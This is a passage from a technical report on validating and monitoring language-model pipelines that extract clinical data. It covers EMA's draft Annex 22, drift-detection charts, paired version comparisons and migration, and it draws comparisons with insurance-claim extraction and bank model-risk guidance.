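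This is a good reason for caution, but it supports rules against the other difficulties more than a rule about determinism. A company that runs its own frozen model doesn't have to worry about a vendor's updates. Drapeau thinks it's impossible to prove that test cases were absent from a commercial model's training data. But the draft lets companies collect test data after training ends. Notes written after a frozen model's release can't have been in its training data, although older notes from the same template might have been. A team can use confidence scores if it sets the threshold on records with settled answers.

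A better rule for clinical data would require a frozen model version, a log of every run, and separate limits on the error rate and run-to-run variation. Deterministic serving is still worth using where it is available, because being able to regenerate any entry easily justifies the slowdown that Suzuki measured.

Drapeau proposes testing the reviewer and the model together, much as drug companies test a whole filling process in a media fill. Operators carry out the sterile filling process with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the room, equipment and staff pass or fail together. The equivalent for a language model would test whether a particular reviewer, using a particular model version for a particular task, catches invented references or altered facts under realistic time pressure. This is close to the planted-error test for clinical summaries, but usefully adds a reassessment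 whenever the version or task changes.

### The consultation and the 2026 workshop

The consultation ended on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). At a meeting with EMA on 4 February 2026, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework". The regulators took no position and passed the request to the group revising the draft.

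By May the drafters were openly considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, told O'Connell for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that they had to decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing between deterministic and probabilistic models. The rule would instead be based on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a company could reduce the risks.

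EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was public, and EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) scheduled speakers from three industry and professional associations to lead all six topics. The drafters reviewed the contributions in private on the second day. On its *Good manufacturing practice* page, EMA asked how reliably guardrails (controls that check or block outputs) can stop hallucinations and invented data, and what evidence would prove it. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models regardless of the safeguards. The suitability of the decision would be a more useful dividing line than determinism, because it depends on how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to notice it.

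Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that regulators are reconsidering the exclusion. That seems right, but EMA has not announced a decision. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA expects a report from the workshop, but neither the report nor a final text seems to have been published by early December. The inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

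### Clinical trials have separate rules

EMA's 2023 guideline on computerised systems is the relevant document when a company uses a language model to read hospital notes for a clinical trial in Europe. It covers systems that create or capture trial data, including AI and the electronic medical records that investigators use. In the trial of the new blood thinner, it would apply to the model that records severe bleeds.

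The guideline defines validation as documenting that a system's requirements can be "consistently fulfilled" until the system goes out of use. A model whose outputs vary can meet this definition if the requirement is an error rate below 1%, but not if the requirement is that it return the same entry on every run. The company therefore has to write its requirements carefully. The effort it puts into validation should depend on how far the system could affect participants' safety and the reliability of the results. The guideline also covers test plans, release into use, periodic review and change control.

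Trial sponsors remain responsible even when they buy the system from a vendor. In a notice to sponsors, EMA allows them to rely on a vendor's test documents only if they have assessed the vendor's work as adequate, and they may still have to do more testing themselves. A vendor's benchmark scores would hardly be enough for the bleeding endpoint, because they don't show how the model performs with the trial's own prompt and notes.

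More specific rules are planned. According to the June minutes, a mature draft of an annex on computerised systems in trials is due in late 2026. Separate guidance on AI in clinical development was still being scoped and drafted in June, and EMA (2026) aims to complete it in 2027. That guidance will matter more for extracted clinical data than Annex 22, and its drafters will have to decide whether to copy Annex 22's requirement that models be deterministic.

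## Monitoring after acceptance, when models and records change

An acceptance test covers one version of a system and the records of one period, and both soon change. Yet *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after launch in 2024.

### Four kinds of change

Performance can drift for four main reasons. A frozen test set (a fixed set of records with settled answers) detects only two of them.

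| What changes | Example | Sign in the outputs | Does a frozen test set detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor updates or retires it | A shift everywhere on one day | Yes |
| The prompt or the software around it | A search covers two years of notes instead of all of them | A shift on the release date | Yes, if the test runs the whole pipeline |
| Note templates and writing habits | A clinic adopts an AI scribe | A shift in one clinic, or a slow one | No |
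| The patients | An epidemic fills the wards | A different mix of diagnoses and ages | No |

A team can rerun a frozen set every week, even if the vendor has announced no change, because the rerun needs no new expert review, at least for fields with fixed entries. This is a sensible precaution because commercial models can change while keeping the same version name, as Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. The problem became widely known in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June.

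Changes to the software around the model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. Duke University's health system runs Scout, a tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.7% of tasks in May 2026 searched the patient's whole history. By July, Duke had replaced that option with a two-year window, partly to save money, though users could still enter earlier dates by hand. After such a change, a clinician who asks about a 2019 operation without changing the dates might find nothing. A test that gives the model stored notes would miss the problem because neither the model nor the question has changed.

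New writing habits are harder to detect, and AI is now one of their causes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records of 300 hospital stays from before language models existed. Other models then wrote a hospital summary from each record. When AI text made up half the record, the main model's summaries were rated 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the same amount of copied human text was inserted. In a second experiment, the researchers planted an unconfirmed diagnosis in a note. It reappeared as a possibility in 16 to 25% of the main model's summaries, but overall quality scores showed no detectable change. A frozen set of older notes would contain none of this AI text.

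The best-known example of a changing patient population involves an older kind of model. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require* reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, an algorithm at Penn Medicine became 7 percentage points worse at predicting which patients would die.

To detect the last two changes, experts must compare the outputs with fresh samples of live records. All four changes can affect the error rate in a fresh sample, so that rate alone can't identify the cause. If the error rate rises in the fresh sample but stays steady in the frozen set, the notes or the patients have probably changed. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate check in which Stanford's hospital periodically extracts some test patients' records again and compares them with the stored versions,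 which can reveal a broken data feed.

The fresh sample has to be random if it is used to estimate an error rate. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose developers review live conversations every week to find recurring failures, explicitly not to estimate a single accuracy rate.

### A control chart for the weekly error rate

Suppose a pipeline had a 2% error rate when it passed its acceptance test, and experts now review 400 random records a week. They should find about eight errors, but chance alone will produce five in some weeks and twelve in others. A control chart plots the weekly rate and sets an alarm limit, usually three standard deviations (three sigma) above the baseline:

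limit = 0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400) = 0.041, or 4.1%

The alarm therefore triggers at 17 errors in a week. A stable system would reach that number by chance only about once in six years. But if the true error rate rises to 3%, each week has only about a 10% chance of producing 17 or more errors, so the alarm would take ten weeks on average to trigger. With 50 reviews a week, the limit would be 7.9%.

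The chart is slow because it treats each week separately, so a run of slightly bad weeks doesn't count as evidence of a change. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess errors across weeks. Each week the team takes the number of errors, subtracts an allowance and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The allowance lies between the count expected at the old error rate and the count expected at the rate the team wants to detect. Here those counts are 8 and 12, and the allowance is 10. The chart signals an alarm when the running total reaches 10.

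| Week | Errors in 400 records | Errors minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | +3 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | +2 | 6 |
| 5 | 14 | +4 | 10 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would have triggered the first chart. With these settings, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm roughly once in seven years and detects a rise to 3% in a little over five weeks on average. If the pipeline processes 5,000 records a week, the extra percentage point adds 50 wrong entries a week, or about 270 before the CUSUM chart signals and about 510 before the first chart does. For a jump to 4%, the two charts are about equally fast, at just over two weeks. The team can also use the last week in which the CUSUM total was zero to estimate when the error rate rose, and so which rows to recheck.

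A fixed baseline can mislead when the patients change, because a month with many long, complicated records will produce more errors even if the system handles each type of record as well as before. Surgeons face the same problem when they monitor deaths. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point to risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, which compare each result with the one expected for that case, and propose using them to track how often clinicians disagree with an LLM judge. A hospital could adjust extraction errors in the same way if it knows the error rates for short and long records.

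### Comparing two versions on the same records

When the team knows a change is coming, it can run the old and new versions on the same records. Suppose the frozen set has 1,000 records, and the old version gets 20 wrong and the new one 30.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 968 | 12 | 980 |
| **Old version wrong** | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

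If the two results came from separate samples of 1,000 records, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the 14 records on which one version was right and the other wrong, leaving out the 986 on which both were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the right one on any of those 14 records, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would have a probability of only 1.3%. The new version is therefore very probably worse.

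Pairing helps here because the versions share 18 errors. If they shared only one, the split would be 29 to 19, which chance could easily explain. Some disagreements also come from run-to-run variation, so the team should run the old version twice to see how often its outputs differ.

A small test set will rarely reveal a significant difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the new version is safe. Even if the 14 records split evenly, the new version could still be 0.6 percentage points worse at 95% confidence. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend setting acceptance criteria or non-inferiority criteria (limits on how much worse the new version may be) before the comparison. As with the original acceptance test, a team that revises its prompt after seeing the failures needs unused records for the release decision.

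The same method works on live records without settled answers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, suggests measuring how often two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, and using the differences to decide what to inspect. Suppose the versions disagree on a yes/no field in 100 of 5,000 live records, so exactly one version is right in each of the 100. If reviewers find that the old version was right 70 times and the new one 30 times, the new version made 40 more errors, and its error rate is 0.8 percentage points higher. The other 4,900 records can't affect this difference, but they may contain errors that both versions made, so the comparison doesn't give either version's error rate.

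### Warning signs that need no expert review

Expert review is expensive, so teams also watch signals that software can calculate from every output. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends tracking missing values, output rates and how often users override the system. These signals can prompt an earlier review, but each can also give a false alarm or fail to reveal a drop in accuracy.

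The share of empty fields is a good indicator of a broken data feed or a template the model can't read. It is misleading when a new model guesses where the old one left a blank, because the drop in empty fields looks like an improvement even though more entries are wrong.

The share of positives, such as patients with metastases at diagnosis, may change because the patients have changed. It can also stay the same because new misses and new false alarms cancel out. *TRIAGE* warns that stable totals can hide drift in a subgroup. If one of ten equally large clinics adopts a new template and its share of positives drops from 6% to 3%, the overall share falls only from 6% to 5.7%. A separate chart for each clinic would make the drop much easier to see.

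User corrections depend on how carefully people check. At Stanford, only about 5% of the people who used the hospital's chat tool gave feedback on its answers. A fall in corrections could mean that outputs improved or that users got tired of checking. Edit counts also combine changes in style with changes in substance. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares 71,173 pairs of AI drafts and final note sections for shifts between everyday and clinical vocabulary, and many edits of that kind correct no fact. If clinicians see only flagged patients, their corrections also can't reveal patients who should have been flagged but weren't.

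Judge scores can also change because the judge itself drifts. The LLM judge in the worked acceptance test catches 80% of wrong entries and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones, so at a true error rate of 2%, it flags 4.5% of all entries. If an update makes it wrongly flag 4% of correct entries, the total rises to 5.5%, the same as if the pipeline's error rate had risen to 3.3% with the original judge.

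*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with an anchor set, a frozen test set for the judge. People label the items once, and the current judge rescores them throughout monitoring. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these items, so if the scores move, the judge has changed. Li tested this on general chatbot answers and on summaries of online posts. In the main configuration, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs where one Gemini judge replaced another. A common alternative, which repeats a significance test at the 5% level after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because each test is another chance for a false alarm.

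An anchor set can't reveal an error that the judge's instructions don't cover. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a scribe that leaves out advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't include follow-up advice, its scores can stay high as the omission becomes more common. The risk increases when a team picks the prompt with the best judge score, since this favours prompts whose errors the judge misses.

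### What Stanford and Duke found

Stanford's hospital system has one of the best-documented monitoring programmes. Its tool, ChatEHR, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record and also runs seven automations, which are fixed tasks such as screening patients for hospice care. Each new automation gets a test set with answers from clinicians, and the team reruns the test whenever a vendor updates or retires the model. The published account by Shah and colleagues doesn't include the scores from these reruns.

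They do report errors in ChatEHR's summaries, which they measured with an adapted version of VeriFact and a Gemini model as the judge.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Statements contradicting the record, per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |

The figures show no sign of deterioration, although access grew from about 150 pilot users to about 7,000 eligible clinicians. They are weak evidence of improvement, because the paper gives no confidence intervals and the new users may have asked for summaries of simpler records.

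In the talk *Trust but verify*, Keyes (2025), a data scientist at Stanford, described an automated monitoring report for August that compared three models in ChatEHR. GPT-4o mini, already an old model, hallucinated far more than the other two, and the report led to a recommendation to retire it. The recommendation was probably right, but ChatEHR chooses a model partly by the length of the record, so the three models may have been given different kinds of records. Running all three on the same records would have shown whether the models themselves accounted for the difference.

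Stanford also adds clinicians' verdicts on live outputs to its test sets. This keeps the sets current, but a score on this year's larger set isn't comparable with last year's. The team can fix this by reporting the score on the original records separately.

Duke's Scout completed 80,465 tasks for 2,635 users between September 2025 and August 2026. Scout logs each use of a saved prompt with the response and its citations, so Duke can retest the prompt after a model change and find users whom a defect may have affected. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary prompt noticed that the model sometimes misread written doses and added them up to wrong but plausible totals. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, and later extended this rule to all users. The team also found a defect that could have let Scout answer without evidence,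 so it added two tests that run before every release.

Most of Scout's saved prompts get much less scrutiny. Only two of the 752 had completed approval for the whole health system. A prompt can be shared with up to about five people once it has been tested on at least five cases and succeeded in more than 85% of them. If it is tested on five cases, it must succeed in all of them, but a prompt that fails for one patient in five would still pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds.

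### Moving to a new version

A planned change can follow a fixed sequence:

1. **Pin the version.** The team requests a dated model version instead of a name that always points to the newest one. It also records the prompt, settings and supporting software.
2. **Get notice.** The contract should require the vendor to announce updates and retirements early enough for the remaining steps. If parallel running takes a month and a failed version needs another month of repairs and retesting, three months is a reasonable minimum.
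3. **Rerun the frozen set.** The team compares the versions with a paired test and a limit fixed in advance.
4. **Run both versions in parallel.** Only the old version's outputs enter the data while reviewers read the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this kind of shadow running for high-risk uses, and limited rollouts with stopping rules for features that influence what users do.
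5. **Switch, and be ready to roll back.** *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, a named approver, an audit trail and a rollback plan for each update.

A hospital can't roll back to a model that the vendor has switched off, so it should finish moving to the replacement well before the retirement date. It can keep a downloaded model for as long as it has suitable hardware. If it has no earlier model to return to, the fallback may be manual abstraction. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on an alarm. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's framework, which specifies for each measure when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do.

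### When two versions have filled one dataset

After the switch, the data contain rows from both versions, so even an improvement can distort them. Suppose 5.7% of a registry's patients have metastases at diagnosis every year. If the old version finds 85% of them and the new one 95%, and neither raises false alarms, the recorded share rises from 4.8% to 5.4%. A researcher could mistake this for a real increase in late diagnoses. The switch can also bias treatment comparisons. If a drug came into use around the same time, the new version will have processed most of the notes for patients who took it, and the old version most of the notes for the comparison group. This produces the differential errors described in the cohort section.

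Reprocessing every old record with the new version removes the break. Computing costs are rarely the obstacle. At Scout's average cost of $1.12 per task in early August 2026, rereading 10,000 charts would cost about $11,200. Validation takes more work, because a version that passed on current notes may do badly on templates from ten years ago. Reprocessing can also overwrite manual corrections and change results that are already published.

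If the registry keeps the old rows, it should store the model and prompt version with each one. It can then run both versions on a random sample of records from before and after the switch and have experts settle the disagreements. The comparison shows how much of a trend comes from the software change. A single correction factor is enough only if the difference between versions is the same across hospitals and treatments.

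Reprocessing is the better choice for a study that spans the switch, if the original notes are still available and the new version passes testing on a sample of old notes. The registry should keep the earlier file unchanged so anyone can still check the studies that used it.

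## Insurance claims and bank models

Insurers and banks can check some of their models' predictions against what later happens, because a claim eventually closes at a known cost and a borrower repays or defaults. Later events rarely reveal a wrong entry in a clinical dataset, so a hospital has to keep paying experts to reread charts.

### From claim files to actuarial variables

Insurers that cover injuries hold many of the same documents as hospitals. Actuaries, who estimate what claims will cost, mostly work with numbers and codes, so the text in these documents goes unused unless someone reads and codes it. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reads such text for workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, funded the work.

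The prototype mainly uses GPT-4o mini, now an old model. It first reads each document separately, then combines the results into variables such as injury severity, litigation risk and expected final cost. The team tested 14 of the 36 variables.

Documents in one claim often conflict, so the software weights them by type, age, relevance to the variable and the model's stated confidence. A settlement note has a type weight of 1.0, a letter from a doctor 0.95 and a phone transcript 0.45. If a worker says on the phone that his back is just sore and a specialist later reports a fractured vertebra, the specialist's letter should prevail. The team chose the weights by judgement and warns that bad ones would make the software systematically misclassify severity. Clinical projects could still borrow the idea; for example, the cardiac registry whose sources gave different arrival times could rank those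 sources in advance.

### What the insurance study measured

The team built its test claims from artificial patient histories. A language model turned each history into clinical notes and added phone transcripts, adjusters' notes and other documents. Because the histories existed before the documents, the team could in principle have scored extracted values against known answers, but the paper doesn't report such scores. The program that wrote the notes didn't keep the original structured data in its output, and a medical history contains no true value for litigation risk.

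Two pharmacists' opinions served as the reference. They rated the outputs for 20 claims on ten quality measures, from 1 to 5, and their average scores were 4.01 and 4.22. The paper's summary presents this as an extraction accuracy of at least 4 out of 5, but the measures also cover reasoning, safety and ethics, so the scores don't mean that 80% of the values were right. Despite the high average, at least 7% of the second pharmacist's scores must have been 1 or 2, because the scores had a standard deviation of 1.25.

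The pharmacists differed by two points or more on 38 of the 200 ratings, and a third reviewer settled those. About 60% of these differences were between neighbouring severity categories, such as moderate and major. Clearer definitions of the categories might help in these cases as much as a better model.

The pharmacists also saw the model's answer before they judged it, which may have made them more lenient. If they had first filled in the 14 variables themselves, the team would have had a reference standard and a human agreement rate, as in Flatiron's tests. The sample is also small. Even 20 error-free claims would be compatible with errors in up to 14% of all claims.

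The model's confidence scores look more promising. Values with a score above 0.85 matched the experts' more than 95% of the time, and those between 0.70 and 0.85 did so about 85% of the time. An insurer could use such scores to decide which claims a person should check. But the test covered only 280 values (14 variables in 20 claims), and the paper doesn't report how many fell in each confidence band. Lieberthal and colleagues also acknowledge that language models can easily process text written by language models. Hart and Bergamaschi's models did much worse on real pathology reports than on synthetic ones.

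The test plan includes processing the same documents several times, but the paper reports no results for this test. At the reported cost of $0.50 to $5 per claim, five runs of all 20 claims would have cost at most $500. The paper also proposes testing on real claims and comparing different models, but does neither.

### Why consistent labels matter for reserves

Unlike most clinical extraction studies, this one used the model's output in a calculation. Insurers set aside reserves for claims they haven't finished paying, and the chain ladder method estimates the reserves from how past claims grew. If payments on older claims grew by 5% after a certain age, the method adds 5% to newer claims of that age. The team applied it to 420 synthetic claims, first all together and then separately for minor, moderate and major claims, using the model's severity labels.

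| | Amount still to be paid | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All claims together | $857,325 | 6.5% |
| Separated by severity | $837,063 | 4.0% |
| True amount | $804,928 | |

The improvement is about $20,000 on claims that cost $28.1 million in total, and Lieberthal and colleagues say it is not statistically significant. The result shows that the labels can be used in a standard actuarial method, but it provides almost no evidence that they improve the method.

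Severity labels can help when the mix of claims changes. Suppose payments on major claims grow by another 10% and those on minor claims by 1%. If major claims used to make up 40% of the money paid, the pooled growth rate is 4.6%. If their share rises to 60%, the true rate is 6.4%, but only calculating growth separately for major and minor claims will reveal the change.

The labels must also be consistent over time. Suppose the mix stays at 40% and the insurer has paid $1 million so far, so it has $46,000 left to pay. If the model has always labelled a quarter of the minor claims "major", the forecast is still right, because the past growth rates come from equally mislabelled claims. But if a new model version starts making this mistake and the insurer relabels only the current claims, the forecast jumps to $59,500. Because the forecast depends on consistent labels, the missing repeated-run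 results are a serious gap.

Timing is also a problem because the severity label gives the most weight to settlement notes, but an insurer must set its reserve before the claim settles. A fair test on old claims would show the model only the documents that existed on the date of the estimate. The team lists separating initial from final severity as necessary for real use, but the prototype doesn't do this yet.

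### How banks validate models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on bank models. Their earlier publications had concentrated on validating models, while SR 11-7 also covered development, use and governance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

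A bank typically keeps an inventory of its models and ranks them by materiality, which depends on how much business a model affects and what the bank uses it for. A model that sets the terms of all mortgages gets a thorough validation, while a minor one may only need monitoring in case its use grows. The bank should also consider risks that several models share, such as a common data source. A hospital faces a similar shared risk if it uses one language model to fill its registry, draft its summaries and judge both, because a single vendor update could affect all three tasks.

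The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. Flatiron's and Tortus AI's researchers had the expertise, but they were testing their own employers' products. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

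Outcomes analysis then compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank approves 10,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 2%, and 260 borrowers default instead of the expected 200. If defaults were independent, the total would typically vary by about 14 through chance, so the prediction was clearly too low. The bank learns this without rereading any applications, but it doesn't learn the cause, which could be a recession or an error in the data.

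### Generative AI is outside the main guidance

A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The American Banker article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced the agencies' plans to request information about banks' use of such systems.

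The exclusion can leave part of a pipeline outside the guidance. If a language model extracts existing debts from loan applications and a statistical model uses them to predict default, the guidance covers only the statistical model. But the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk, so a careful validator would still have to check a sample of the extracted debts against the applications.

Supervisors have started to examine generative AI in other ways. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 they were using routine examinations to ask banks about AI. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, gave the agencies a set of questions, document lists and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

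On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners. It creates no new requirements for banks and, following a recent executive order, calls AI "Super Intelligence". Its main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of failure, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

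Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists nondeterminism as one reason for a bank to adapt how often and how independently it tests a system. This approach is closer to FDA's than to the draft European rule for drug factories. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare failures that could do serious harm. Hospitals likewise need to distinguish rare, dangerous errors, such as a tenfold dose, from average performance.

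These banking documents set out principles but give no test results for a language model. Of the systems described earlier, Duke's Scout comes closest to a ranked inventory, because the testing a saved prompt needs depends on how widely staff share it.

### Four differences between the fields

The table compares typical cases. Individual uses within each field can differ.

| | Cancer registry entry | Injury claim | Bank loan |
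|---|---|---|---|
| Does the truth appear later? | Rarely | The final cost does, sometimes after years | Yes, but only for approved loans |
| Who bears the error? | Patients and people who rely on the research | The insurer if reserves are wrong, the worker if it wrongly refuses treatment | The bank for a bad loan, the applicant for a wrong refusal |
| How fast can someone reverse it? | Quickly in the database, slowly in a published study | At the next estimate for reserves, perhaps never for delayed treatment | Quickly for a refusal, with difficulty once the money is paid out |
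| Can the output wait for a check? | Usually | Usually, for reserves | Usually for loans, rarely for fraud alerts |

The first two rows are connected because a company tends to learn from later events about errors that lose it money, but not about errors that hurt the customer. If a model misreads an application and the bank refuses a good borrower, the bank never sees whether that person would have repaid. To find such errors, it has to reread a random sample of refused applications, just as a hospital has to read charts that its model excluded from a cohort.

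An insurer's own actions can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If the model predicts a lawsuit, for example, the insurer may settle early to avoid one. The final cost of a claim can be used to check the prediction, but not each entry behind it. A claim with the wrong injury severity recorded can still close at about the expected cost, much as survival curves can match when individual dates are wrong.

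Outcomes also arrive too late to test models that change often. If a claim takes five years to close, the insurer will probably have retired the model long before the claim's final cost can be used to test it. Experts therefore still need to review a sample of outputs from the version in use, even when the true outcomes will eventually be known.

The last two rows determine how much checking an output should get before anyone uses it. The OCC framework distinguishes people who approve each output from people who monitor the system and can intervene. A fraud alert may have to rely on monitoring because a payment can't wait long. A registry entry can often wait a week, so a registry has little reason to release doubtful entries unchecked.

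### Which methods transfer

Fixing a pass mark in advance and calculating the sample size work the same way for claims and loan files as for medical records. Repeated runs, planted errors and paired comparisons of two model versions also transfer, because none of these methods depends on what the documents are about. Expert review transfers too, but different variables need different experts. Pharmacists can judge medical complexity, but an insurer would want a claims lawyer to judge litigation risk. Those experts will also make mistakes, so double review is as useful here as in cancer data.

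Other methods depend on medicine. Asgari and colleagues graded errors by their possible effect on a patient's care. An insurer can often measure the harm in money, which makes it easier to derive a tolerable error rate, at least for errors the insurer itself pays for. The rule that a cancer has progressed only if a treating clinician says so has no direct equivalent in a loan file. Diagnosis codes were a poor check on the substance use extractions, but an insurer's payment system records exactly what it has paid. Software can check every extracted payment against that record, though it can't check severity or litigation risk this way.

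Hospitals could use outcomes analysis more than they do, because some clinical entries predict an event. In the invented lung cancer note, for example, the plan is to start pembrolizumab next week, and the pharmacy's records will later show whether the patient received it. Suppose the share of patients with such an entry who receive the drug within a month falls from its usual 90% to 70%. Either more treatment plans are changing or the model has begun to misread the notes. Reviewers could find out which by reading a few dozen charts.
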